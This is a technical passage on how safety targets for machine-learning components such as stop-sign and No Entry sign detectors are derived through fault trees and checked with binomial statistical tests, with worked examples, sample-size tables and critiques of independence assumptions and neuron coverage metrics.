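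Minimum endogenous mortality doesn't require an earlier machine for comparison, so it can be applied to a machine unlike any before it. GAMAB can't, and many learned components do things that no earlier machine did. Positive risk balance can still be used for these components, but only if people already do the task and there are records of their accidents. The factory vehicle, for example, would be compared with forklift drivers.

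Even for driving, choosing the human baseline takes some care. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate, because the target should reflect the roads where the car will operate and whether pedestrians and cyclists bear more of the risk. It also raises the option of comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle as the standard, which is harder to beat than the average car on the road. Restricting a system to easy roads can also make its target stricter, since human drivers have fewer accidents there too.

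The benchmark can be a count of collisions instead of deaths. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448 in which a car's emergency braking system brakes for no reason and another car may hit it from behind, a kind of failure that the stop-sign example treats as harmless. The system is allowed to brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If vehicles travel M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between needless brakings must be at least M/A kilometres. This bound is strict in that most needless braking causes no collision, but lenient in that it allows as many needless brakings as there are rear-end collisions now, even though the system cannot prevent all of those collisions.

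### Passing the target down through a fault tree

All these limits apply to a whole system, and a fault tree connects them to the system's parts. The tree starts from an unwanted event and branches into the events that can cause it. Where any one cause is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. Where several causes must occur together, engineers multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent.

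CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), a report by the European electrotechnical standards body, since replaced by a later edition, splits this work between the railway authority and the supplier. The authority identifies the hazards and sets a tolerable rate for each. The supplier designs the signalling system and divides each rate among the system's functions, then among its equipment. It must also check every assumption of independence. Two functions are independent only if no single cause, random or systematic, can make both fail.

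This example uses invented numbers to show how a tree could produce the bound for the stop-sign detector. Suppose the car may fail to stop at no more than 2 in 100,000 stop signs. The engineers allocate half of this to the brakes and control software, and the other half, 10⁻⁵, to cases in which the car has no information about the sign. This happens only if the camera component misses the sign without a warning and the car's digital map lacks it. If the map lacks one sign in 200, the component may miss at most 10⁻⁵ / 0.005 = 0.002 of the signs, which is the accepted bound.

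The division by 0.005 is valid only if the component is as likely to miss a sign that is on the map as one that is not. Many of the signs not on the map will be temporary ones at roadworks, where they may stand crooked or be covered in dust. If the component misses 2% of the signs not on the map, the car overlooks 0.005 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁴ of all signs, ten times the allowance, even though the component's average miss rate may still be below 0.002.

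### An aircraft that warns of No Entry signs

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, carries such a derivation through to a neural network. His example is an aircraft emergency braking system with a forward-facing camera. While the aircraft taxis, the network detects No Entry signs, and the system alerts the pilots when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Pai adapts the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, but omits automatic braking from the analysis.

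The pilots are responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The analysis therefore rates a malfunction of the alert as minor, meaning it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. American aviation guidance allows a minor failure condition a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

In the fault tree, the alert can malfunction because of a fault in the cockpit warning system, the braking controller or the sign detection that feeds the controller. Any one of these faults is enough because the system has a single channel with no backup. The tree omits logic errors in conventional software, as is usual in aviation, but gives the learned component its own failure probability.

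The limit for the alert is 4×10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours. The component's share for missed signs is a tenth of that, or 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit per sign is 2×10⁻⁴, although Pai states it as a limit per taxi operation.

The network examines twelve images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Seven misses therefore mean that the component overlooks the sign. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the probability of seven or more misses is

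Σ C(12, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 5.0×10⁻⁵,

where k runs from 7 to 12 and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. This is a quarter of the permitted 2×10⁻⁴. The component would use up the whole allowance at a miss rate of about 0.124 per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that overlooks a sign in every tenth picture thus seems good enough for a component that may overlook one sign in 5,000.

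The result depends heavily on the confirmation threshold. If the component needed seven detections instead of six, six misses would be enough to lose the sign, and the probability of losing it would rise to 5.4×10⁻⁴, well above the limit. With a threshold of five, the probability would fall to 3.4×10⁻⁶. The 2024 study uses a threshold of five and allows a miss rate of 0.19, which it calculates with a Poisson distribution. With those values, the formula above gives a probability of about 4×10⁻⁴, twice Pai's limit. A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and concedes that ignoring them makes his requirements too optimistic.

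### When misses come in runs

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the twelve images are independent. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, allowing three seconds for the pilot to react. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images, so low sun or a parked vehicle may well hide the sign in all of them.

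To see how much this matters, suppose that each approach to a sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean 0.1. Misses within one approach are then correlated, because some approaches are easy and others are hard. The network meets the requirement of 0.1 per image in every row of this table.

| Correlation between two images of a sign | Probability of seven or more misses | Multiple of the permitted 2×10⁻⁴ |
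|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.00044 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.02 is enough to exceed the limit, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are surely more correlated than that. The average miss rate does not reveal this problem. If the network misses the sign in every image on one approach in 5,000, those approaches alone reach the limit, but they raise the average miss rate per image by only about 0.0002.

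Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the network's answers are not independent. The first of his two arguments for the derivation is that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", because random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. This is unconvincing because a network that is right on most approaches and wrong throughout a few also lies between these extremes, and it can meet the limit per image while missing the target per sign.

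His second argument is better. He uses the binomial model only to specify requirements, and says that the developers must verify the component with realistic, correlated image sequences. One of his requirements is the original limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, so a test on whole approaches would expose the problem. But the safety argument then depends on that test, and the figure of 0.1 per image is little more than a design goal for those training the network. Each approach also counts as a single test case, and any dataset contains far fewer approaches than images.

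Road vehicles have the same difficulty. Software that tracks objects across images usually relies on a model in which detections are independent over time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this unrealistic for detectors that update frequently. In the case studied in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car loses track of a stopped vehicle ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the chance of missing nine given images in a row would be one in a billion. That figure is not credible for a grey car in fog, because the conditions that cause one miss are likely to cause the next.

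*The missing link* (2021) treats the step from single images to sequences as a separate part of the safety argument. For each hazardous kind of sequence, the developers have to supply a formula that bounds its probability in terms of errors in single images. The formula may vary with the conditions, because the relation between the errors may vary too. An assessor can question this relation because the formula makes it explicit, but someone still has to measure it.

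### Does ISO/PAS 8800 start too late?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the targets for the AI component have already been set. This objection matters most for cars that let the driver look away from the road.

With ordinary driver assistance, the gap does little harm. A lane-keeping system could wrench the steering wheel, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents that, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. The acceptable rate may then be about one failure in 1,000 hours, which test drives of the complete car can demonstrate without a separate figure for the camera software. When the driver is allowed to look away, the permitted failure rates are far too low to demonstrate this way, so the argument has to be built from figures for the components. ISO 21448 suggests deriving these from the criterion for the vehicle but, according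 to the framework, is vague about the method.

No direct reply to the objection seems to have been published, but the design of ISO/PAS 8800 suggests one. It leaves the hazard analysis to the vehicle's developers, much as the railway procedure leaves it to the railway authority. Abbaspour and colleagues report that it also recommends deriving AI safety requirements from several sources besides allocated requirements, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses of the AI system and weaknesses discovered in operation. These sources can show what a component must be able to do, but none of them yields a permitted failure probability, so the objection still applies to any argument that needs one.

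The framework's own method begins with a budget for each hazardous scenario, such as a slower car cutting in. The rate of injuries from the scenario is

λ(injury) = λ(scenario) · p(wrong behaviour) · p(collision) · p(injury),

where each probability is conditional on the events before it. Suppose the scenario may use 1% of the 1.5×10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour from the earlier example, and that a car cuts in once every ten hours. If half of all wrong reactions lead to a collision and 3% of collisions to a severe injury, the car may react wrongly to one cut-in in a million. (All the figures in this budget except the 1.5×10⁻⁷ are invented for illustration.)

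The engineers check the design against such budgets with a simulation that draws random traffic situations and sensor errors. They use it instead of the fault tree because a fault tree treats a part as either working or failed, while the error in a distance measurement is continuous and depends on the weather and on how other vehicles move. The simulation can represent errors with a common cause if the engineers know of the cause and have data on it.

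Redundancy makes the component figures easier to reach. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. In the framework's calculation, the combination has a failure probability of 1.1×10⁻⁵, and a black-box test of the combined system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. This hundredfold reduction in testing again depends on independence, which the example assumes because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. Sensors that use different physics are less likely to fail together, but at least two of these three cannot detect a pedestrian behind a van.

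### The choice of criterion

A fault tree can show that a component's target follows from the system's target, but not that anyone should accept the risk at the top of the tree. *Risk criteria*, guidance from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes the numerical values as an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

People accept more risk when they choose it and benefit from it. Junietz and colleagues report older studies in which people accepted about 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year at work but only 10⁻⁶ from risks imposed on them. They therefore propose different limits for different groups. Users of an automated car may face slightly more risk than human drivers do today, because they chose the car and benefit from it. For other road users, new risks from all automated cars together should stay below 2.5×10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year.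 Each car's permitted share of that risk shrinks as the fleet grows, so a component that met its target at launch could later miss it without having changed. Beyond about 1.6 million automated cars in Germany, the limit for other road users becomes stricter than the one for the cars' users.

Each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the existing fleet, but within five to ten years it had the lowest rate of all. Applying GAMAB strictly from the first day would have grounded these aircraft. Junietz and colleagues conclude that society should tolerate a small extra risk at the start and demand much better performance later. Passengers on the early flights might have disagreed, and accident statistics can't settle whether it was fair to expose them to more risk so that later flights would be safer.

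Several criteria in different units can also apply at once. *Risk Management Core* (2023) mentions deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a general positive balance of risk. To combine them, somebody has to decide how many severe injuries are as bad as one death. Junietz and colleagues assume ten and note that no standard weighting exists.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, explain that the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation set general safety objectives and leave threshold values to technical standards. Where the standards give no value, the manufacturer chooses one and has to pay for meeting it. This is a problem because, as Norway's petroleum safety regulator, PTIL/PSA, says in a presentation on acceptance criteria, weak criteria are the right choice from a business perspective.

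## Statistical testing: showing that the failure probability is below the bound

Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 200 of 100,000 stop signs in a test. Its observed failure rate equals the accepted bound of 0.002, but a somewhat worse detector could easily have achieved the same result by luck, so the test does not show that the true failure rate is within the bound. Kläs and colleagues therefore require fewer than 149 misses at their confidence level of 0.9999.

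### From a count of failures to an upper bound

The calculation treats the test as n independent draws from the operational profile, on each of which the component fails with the same unknown probability p. The number of failures X then has a binomial distribution, and the probability of at most k failures is

P(X ≤ k; p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to k.

For a given k, this probability falls as p rises, because a worse component is less likely to do so well. A tester can therefore find the upper bound U by raising p from the observed rate k/n until the probability falls to 1 − CL, where CL is the confidence level. A component with a failure probability above U would have had less than a 1 − CL chance of doing this well.

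Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to control software whose vendor keeps the inner workings secret. The paper gives U as the CL quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can evaluate.

A tester who only needs to know whether U is at or below the accepted bound p₀ doesn't have to compute U. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true exactly when P(X ≤ k; p₀) ≤ 1 − CL. A detector with a failure probability of exactly 0.002 has a 0.0095% chance of at most 149 misses in 100,000 images, and a 0.013% chance of at most 150. A confidence level of 0.9999 requires this chance to be at most 0.01%, so the exact calculation allows 149 misses, one more than Kläs and colleagues allow.

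The test guarantees that a detector whose failure probability equals the bound passes with a probability of at most 0.01%, and a worse detector is even less likely to pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a lower limit on a success probability, for every sample size and without approximation. The true risk of error is usually slightly below the nominal one because the number of failures is always a whole number.

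Textbook formulas based on the normal distribution do not have this property. The most common one gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, so ten correct answers out of ten would give a detector a failure probability of exactly zero. GS and colleagues reject such formulas for safety work because they are unreliable for probabilities near zero, where safety targets lie.

The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the individual detector that passed. If a supplier submits 10,000 different detectors, all slightly worse than the bound, about one of them will pass a test with a confidence level of 0.9999. To say how probable it is that a detector that passed meets the bound, an assessor also needs a judgment of how good it was likely to be before the test, which Bayesian methods make explicit.

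### How many tests are enough

If the component does not fail at all, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains of the sum. Setting p to the accepted bound and requiring the result to be at most 1 − CL gives the smallest possible test:

n ≥ ln(1 − CL) / ln(1 − p₀).

The stop-sign detector needs 4,601 images. With a bound of 10⁻⁶, it would need about 9.2 million. The number of images is inversely proportional to the bound but grows only slowly with the confidence level. With the original bound and a confidence level of 0.95, the detector would still need 1,497 images.

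The smallest test is also the hardest to pass. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.001, half the accepted bound, gets through 4,601 images without a miss only 1% of the time. Even a detector twenty times better than the bound fails this test in more than a third of cases. Larger tests can tolerate some misses, which makes them fairer to good components:

| Images with a stop sign | Most misses allowed | Observed rate at that limit | True failure probability at which 95% of tests succeed |
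|---|---|---|---|
| 4,601 | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.00026 |
| 100,000 | 149 | 0.00149 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,835 | 0.00184 | 0.0018 |

The last column shows the figure the developers have to aim for. All four tests give the public the same protection, at most a 0.01% chance of accepting a detector that does not meet the bound. They differ in how much better than the bound the detector has to be.

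At lower confidence levels, too, the upper bound gets closer to the observed failure rate as the number of tests increases. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists upper bounds at 90% confidence. When 10% of the tests fail, the bound is 17.8% after 50 tests, 15.0% after 100 and 13.3% after 200.

To plan a test, a team needs a guess at the true failure probability p and a limit on each of the two errors. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an approximate formula:

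n ≥ (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z₁ and z₂ are quantiles of the standard normal distribution. The value z₁ = 1.645 limits the risk of rejecting a good component to 5%, and z₂ = 3.719 limits the risk of accepting a bad one to 0.01%. For a detector with an expected failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives a sample size of about 47,600 images. The exact calculation gives about 45,000, with at most 56 misses allowed.

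Because of the denominator, testing a component that barely meets its bound takes a very large number of examples. Priye and colleagues illustrate this with a permitted error rate of 10% and 50 groups of cases that all have to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing a given group, a model with a true error rate of 5% needs 450 examples in that group, while a model with a true error rate of 9% needs 13,407.

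A stopping rule can also favour the developer. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, consider a claimed failure probability of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Their rule is to run at least 9,326 tests and accept at most 513 failures. Since 513 failures are 5.5% of 9,326 tests, a component with a true failure probability of 5.5%, the upper limit of the claim, passes about half the time, and a slightly worse one passes nearly as often. To keep false acceptance to 20%, as they intend, the rule would have to allow only about 493 failures.

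A bound on the average failure probability is sometimes not enough. Wiesbrock describes a train that may overlook at most one person in 100 million on the track. If it overlooks one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin, and both groups are equally common, it roughly meets the target on average. He argues that the bound has to hold for each group. Every group then needs its own sample, and each test has to be stricter to keep the overall risk of a false pass the same. In the calculation by Priye and colleagues, the number of examples per group rises from 179 with one group to 287 with five groups and 600 with 500 groups.

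### Unseen, representative and independent test data

The formulas hold only if the component has not seen the test data, the data represent the target application scope, and the samples are drawn independently. They also assume that the labels are correct and that the component is used within that scope. Each of these two assumptions requires its own correction if it fails.

Reusing a test set breaks the first condition. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a detector in turn, all slightly worse than the bound, and stops as soon as one passes. The chance of a false pass can reach 1%, a hundred times the intended risk. The team can correct for this by planning for 100 attempts and testing each at a confidence level of 0.999999, which lowers the number of allowed misses from 149 to about 136. This correction works on a single test set only if the developers learn nothing except that a version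 has failed. If they see which images a version missed, they need a new test set.

Some evidence suggests that test scores overstate how well models perform. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites work in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets built by the same process as the originals. Reuse of the original test sets is one possible explanation, but small differences in how people chose the new images could have the same effect.

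A test set with too many easy scenes violates the second condition. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 20% when there is snow on the sign. If these conditions account for 90%, 9% and 1% of the signs on the road, the detector's failure probability is 0.0038, nearly twice the bound. But if the team collects its 100,000 images in a dry summer, with 99% in clear weather and 1% in rain, the detector will miss about 109 of them and will almost certainly pass.

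The third condition fails when many images come from one drive. Suppose the 100,000 images show 2,000 approaches to a stop sign, with 50 frames each, and the detector either detects the sign in all 50 frames of an approach or misses it in all 50. The limit of 149 missed images then allows at most two missed approaches. A detector with a failure probability of exactly 0.002 will miss four approaches on average, but it has a 24% chance of missing at most two and passing the test, although the nominal risk of this error is 0.01%.

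Real frames are less alike than that, but still too alike for the test to work. If the correlation between two frames of the same approach is 0.5, the 100,000 images carry about as much information on the failure rate as 3,900 independent ones. Even a test without a single miss requires 4,601. Testers can instead draw one frame per approach or count each whole approach as one test case, but either way they must drive past many more signs. Independence is easier to achieve in simulation. GS and colleagues restart their simulation for every trial with a new random starting state and new random disturbances.

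Representativeness is harder, and Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that it is possible for most image data. Dataset builders decide on categories, such as sunny or rainy streets, and fill each with whatever images they can find. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It gives reliable results only under strong assumptions, including that the choice within each category is close to random. The images may still differ from the world in some respect nobody thought of, however many categories the builders control for, and a larger dataset doesn't fix this. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore want evaluators to examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy.

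Their criticism applies most strongly to images from the internet. They accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided X-rays change little from year to year. A car maker could come close to this by saving images at random moments from a fleet in ordinary use. The sample would represent the roads and seasons in which the fleet drove, but the next car model may drive in different ones. Examining a machine learning model's reasoning, however useful, does not give a failure probability to compare with the bound.

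### A probability model of the operational design domain

If a team cannot draw a random sample, it can write down what it believes about the operational profile and sample from that. Wiesbrock's September 2026 report describes a method for this, using automatic trains as the example.

He motivates it with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs four to three.

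For a railway, the weights must cover many more cases than two animals. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in the operational design domain and of their properties and relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, such as a regional line with five sections of track, gentle curves and heavy rain. He assigns a probability to each class and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

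There are too many of these probabilities to enter by hand. The modeller therefore enters only how often each property occurs on its own, using sources such as weather records and railway statistics, and describes the dependencies between properties in simple terms. For example, it does not snow when it is warm, temperature rises towards midday and then falls, and fast lines have gentler curves. Many joint distributions match the individual frequencies, so an algorithm uses optimal transport to choose the one closest to the stated dependencies. A noise setting can loosen dependencies that hold only roughly. The computer then draws random situations from the model, and a simulator turns them into test images.

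The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the situations into classes. In principle, the component should be equally likely to fail on every situation in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice and recommends making the model as fine as resources allow.

Two small experiments by Wiesbrock and Großmann support the basic idea. They first tested an object detector on images chosen to cover every combination of two, three or four features, a common way to test conventional software. The more combinations they required, the less the test data resembled a random sample. They then tested a classifier of pedestrians' attributes whose accuracy, according to its developer, was about 0.955. When all combinations appeared equally often, the measured accuracy was clearly different. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought it much closer to the developer's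 figure, and adding dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. It made little difference whether the frequencies of single attributes came from the dataset or from web statistics and their own experience.

So even a rough model of the distribution seems better than none. But the benchmark in the second experiment was accuracy on the original dataset, not on a real street. The railway model is also only a demonstration, and it assumes that the movements of cars and trains are independent and uniformly distributed. A confidence level calculated from such a model accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for errors in the model itself, such as a wrong estimate of how often it snows.

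A team that knows the weights can also test difficult conditions more often than they occur. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend making the number of tests in each class proportional to the class's share in use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the detector that misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 20% under snow, the rule assigns about 10% of the tests to snow, although only 1% of signs are under snow. The team then estimates the failure probability as precisely as with a random sample more than twice the size. However, it has to know the rough failure rates in advance, and the simple binomial bound no longer applies to the weighted result.

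### Testing to find failures

Much testing of machine learning aims instead to find inputs on which the component fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a warning system that alerts pilots to terrain ahead. A tester finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground at which the alarm sounds too late. This proves that the system can fail, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft get into that situation.

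Adversarial search, in which an algorithm alters an image until the model gets it wrong, is very good at finding failures, but it belongs to the analysis phase because it can't show whether the failure probability is below the bound. Even 500 missed stop signs found this way are no evidence that the probability exceeds 0.002, because the altered images may almost never occur on the road. Finding no failures is no evidence that the bound holds either, since the search may not have covered the inputs that cause them.

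Coverage metrics are meant to show how thorough a set of tests is. For conventional software, engineers measure which lines of code the tests execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an equivalent for neural networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a threshold. Some later metrics divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count only outputs outside the range seen in training, or measure how far the network's response to a test input differs from its responses to training data.

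Neuron coverage figures are hard to interpret. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%, and that networks still misbehave on rare inputs even after tests reach full coverage. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, however, all 10,000 test images from a standard set of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. A coverage of 80% may therefore reflect the choice of network and threshold as much as the thoroughness of the tests.

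A more refined metric from 2023, Neural Coverage, uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that the metric lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing appears to reduce coverage. The metric's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. The metric also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding programs that generate new tests.

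Experiments give little reason to think that coverage predicts safety. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that limited correlation as its main finding, and Goldman and Tsotsos report no significant correlation between coverage metrics and a model's performance or robustness. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that generating tests to raise neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

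Most of this work compares coverage with robustness against altered inputs or with the number of defects found, rather than with failure rates in use. Coverage is unlikely to be linked to failure rates, because two test sets can activate the same neurons even when one consists mostly of clear days and the other mostly of snow, and the component will fail on them at very different rates.

### Probabilities too small to test

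The accepted bound for the stop-sign detector is high enough to check by testing because the digital map backs the detector up. For a function with no backup, the permitted failure probability may be a million times smaller. Researchers recognised long before modern machine learning that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate such a low probability.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is about software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, for which the usual target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing that software meets this target with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several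 independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities as a way to avoid such long tests, because nobody can verify by testing that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that if we know only that a program has run for a certain time without failure, we can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a claim about roughly the next thousand hours, not the next billion. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but did not think it could close the gap.

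*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the automated cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are better. The second figure is much larger because the margin is narrow and because it accounts for the risk of rejecting a good car.

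These results rule out testing the whole system as a black box to show that its failure probability is below the bound. A fault tree instead gives each component a target that testing can show it meets. But the argument then assumes that the components fail independently, and Butler and Finelli's objection to that assumption still applies.

Ray and Thakkar propose combining sampling with mathematical proof. If a proof shows that a program cannot fail on most of its inputs, only the remaining inputs, which occur with probability w, need testing. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, the required number of failure-free runs drops from three billion to three billion times w, as long as the tester can draw inputs directly from the remainder. If w is one in a million, 3,000 runs are enough.

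At each step, the tool DISE decides whether another proof attempt or another sample would reduce the uncertainty more. In one experiment, it needed about 520 runs to decide whether a rare event was more or less frequent than a given threshold. When the threshold was close to the true rate, pure sampling had not decided this after 200,000 runs. Across 126 benchmark programs, DISE determined the exact probability for 59 and pure sampling for none, but the typical interval from pure sampling was narrower.

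The calculation assumes that the tester knows the operational profile exactly. This is a much stronger assumption at 10⁻⁹ than at 0.002, because a rare situation missing from the profile can contribute more to the failure probability than all the situations in it. The tool also handles only programs with whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic. To use the same idea for the stop-sign detector, someone would have to define a large set of camera images by a formula and prove that the network finds the sign in all of them.

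## Correcting the test result for use outside the scope, runtime warnings and wrong labels

A stop-sign detector that misses at most 149 of 100,000 signs passes the binomial test for the accepted bound of 0.002. The result applies on the road only if the cars stay within the target application scope and the test images have the right labels. It also doesn't include the benefit of warnings from a runtime monitor. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues combined all three influences in one calculation. Developers who know how large each influence is can use it to work out how good the test result has to be.

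### The calculation, one term at a time

Let m be the probability that the detector misses a stop sign on a German street. If there is no monitor and the detector is never used outside the scope, the probability p of a safety-related failure is m, and the test has to show that m is at most 0.002.

Now let s be the probability that the car meets a stop sign outside the scope, for example in France or after a change in the sign's design. Then

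p = m(1 − s) + f · s,

where f is the failure probability outside the scope. Nobody can measure f, because the situations outside the scope are endless and no sample represents them. Kläs and colleagues therefore set f to 1, which counts every stop sign outside the scope as a failure. In their example, s is 0.0005. The test then has to show that m is at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.

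Setting f to 1 is pessimistic for a trip to France, where stop signs look almost the same as in Germany. Developers who want to account for this similarity can photograph French signs, test the detector on them and extend the scope to include France.

A runtime monitor works in the detector's favour. If it warns about a share d of the misses, only the remaining misses are safety-related failures:

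p = m(1 − d)(1 − s) + s.

In the example, the detector misses about 200 of 100,000 test signs, and the monitor gives a warning for 85 of these. That is 42.5%, but because 200 misses are a small sample, the lower bound on this share at a confidence level of 0.9999 is only 0.30. With d = 0.30, m may be as high as 0.0021.

The car can also detect some use outside the scope, for instance from its satellite position. Suppose half of this use occurs abroad and the position check catches 99% of that half. The detected share g is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, the last term shrinks to s(1 − g), and the permitted m rises to 0.0025. This holds only if the car does something safe once it detects that it has left the scope, a claim that Loba and colleagues had to add to the argument for their truck.

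Wrong labels reduce this gain. If a branch half covers a stop sign, the person labelling the image may overlook it. The image then never enters the set of stop-sign images, so the test cannot record a miss if the detector overlooks the sign too. Images that are hard for people tend to be hard for models, so the detector may do worse on wrongly labelled images. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a miss. Then m is at most t + e, where t is the miss rate measured in the test and e is the rate of label errors. If e is 0.001, t must not exceed about 0.0015.

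All the terms together give

p ≤ (t + e)(1 − d)(1 − s) + s(1 − g).

Each row of this table includes the corrections from the rows above it. The last column gives the result of the binomial test at a confidence level of 0.9999.

| Correction | Assumed value | Highest permitted bound on the miss rate in the test | Most misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0020 | 149 |
| Use outside the scope | s = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 106 |
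| Warnings about misses | d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 161 |
| Detected use outside the scope | g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 192 |
| Wrong labels | e = 0.001 | 0.0015 | 105 |

The label errors matter most in this example. A label error rate of 0.001 alone would cut the number of allowed misses from 149 to 64.

### Checking the derivation

The formula above differs slightly from the printed one. Kläs and colleagues subtract the monitor's full contribution, m · d, although the monitor contributes only inside the scope. Their factor for m is therefore 1 − s − d instead of (1 − s)(1 − d), so their result omits the small product m · s · d. In the example, this makes the result too optimistic by about 3×10⁻⁷, which is negligible against a bound of 0.002. The error can be serious for a component that often leaves its scope and has a very good monitor. With s at 0.1 and d at 0.95, the factor would be negative, though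 the paper states that d must not exceed 1 − s.

Anyone who reuses the paper's equations should also correct three misprints. The simplified formula for use outside the scope should be 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s), but the printed version lacks the inner "1 −" before m and would give the detector a failure probability of 99.85%. The other two misprints are reversed inequality signs. The true share of misses that the monitor catches must be at least the value in the calculation, and the true rate of visible misses at most the bound from the test. The paper's numerical examples use the correct versions.

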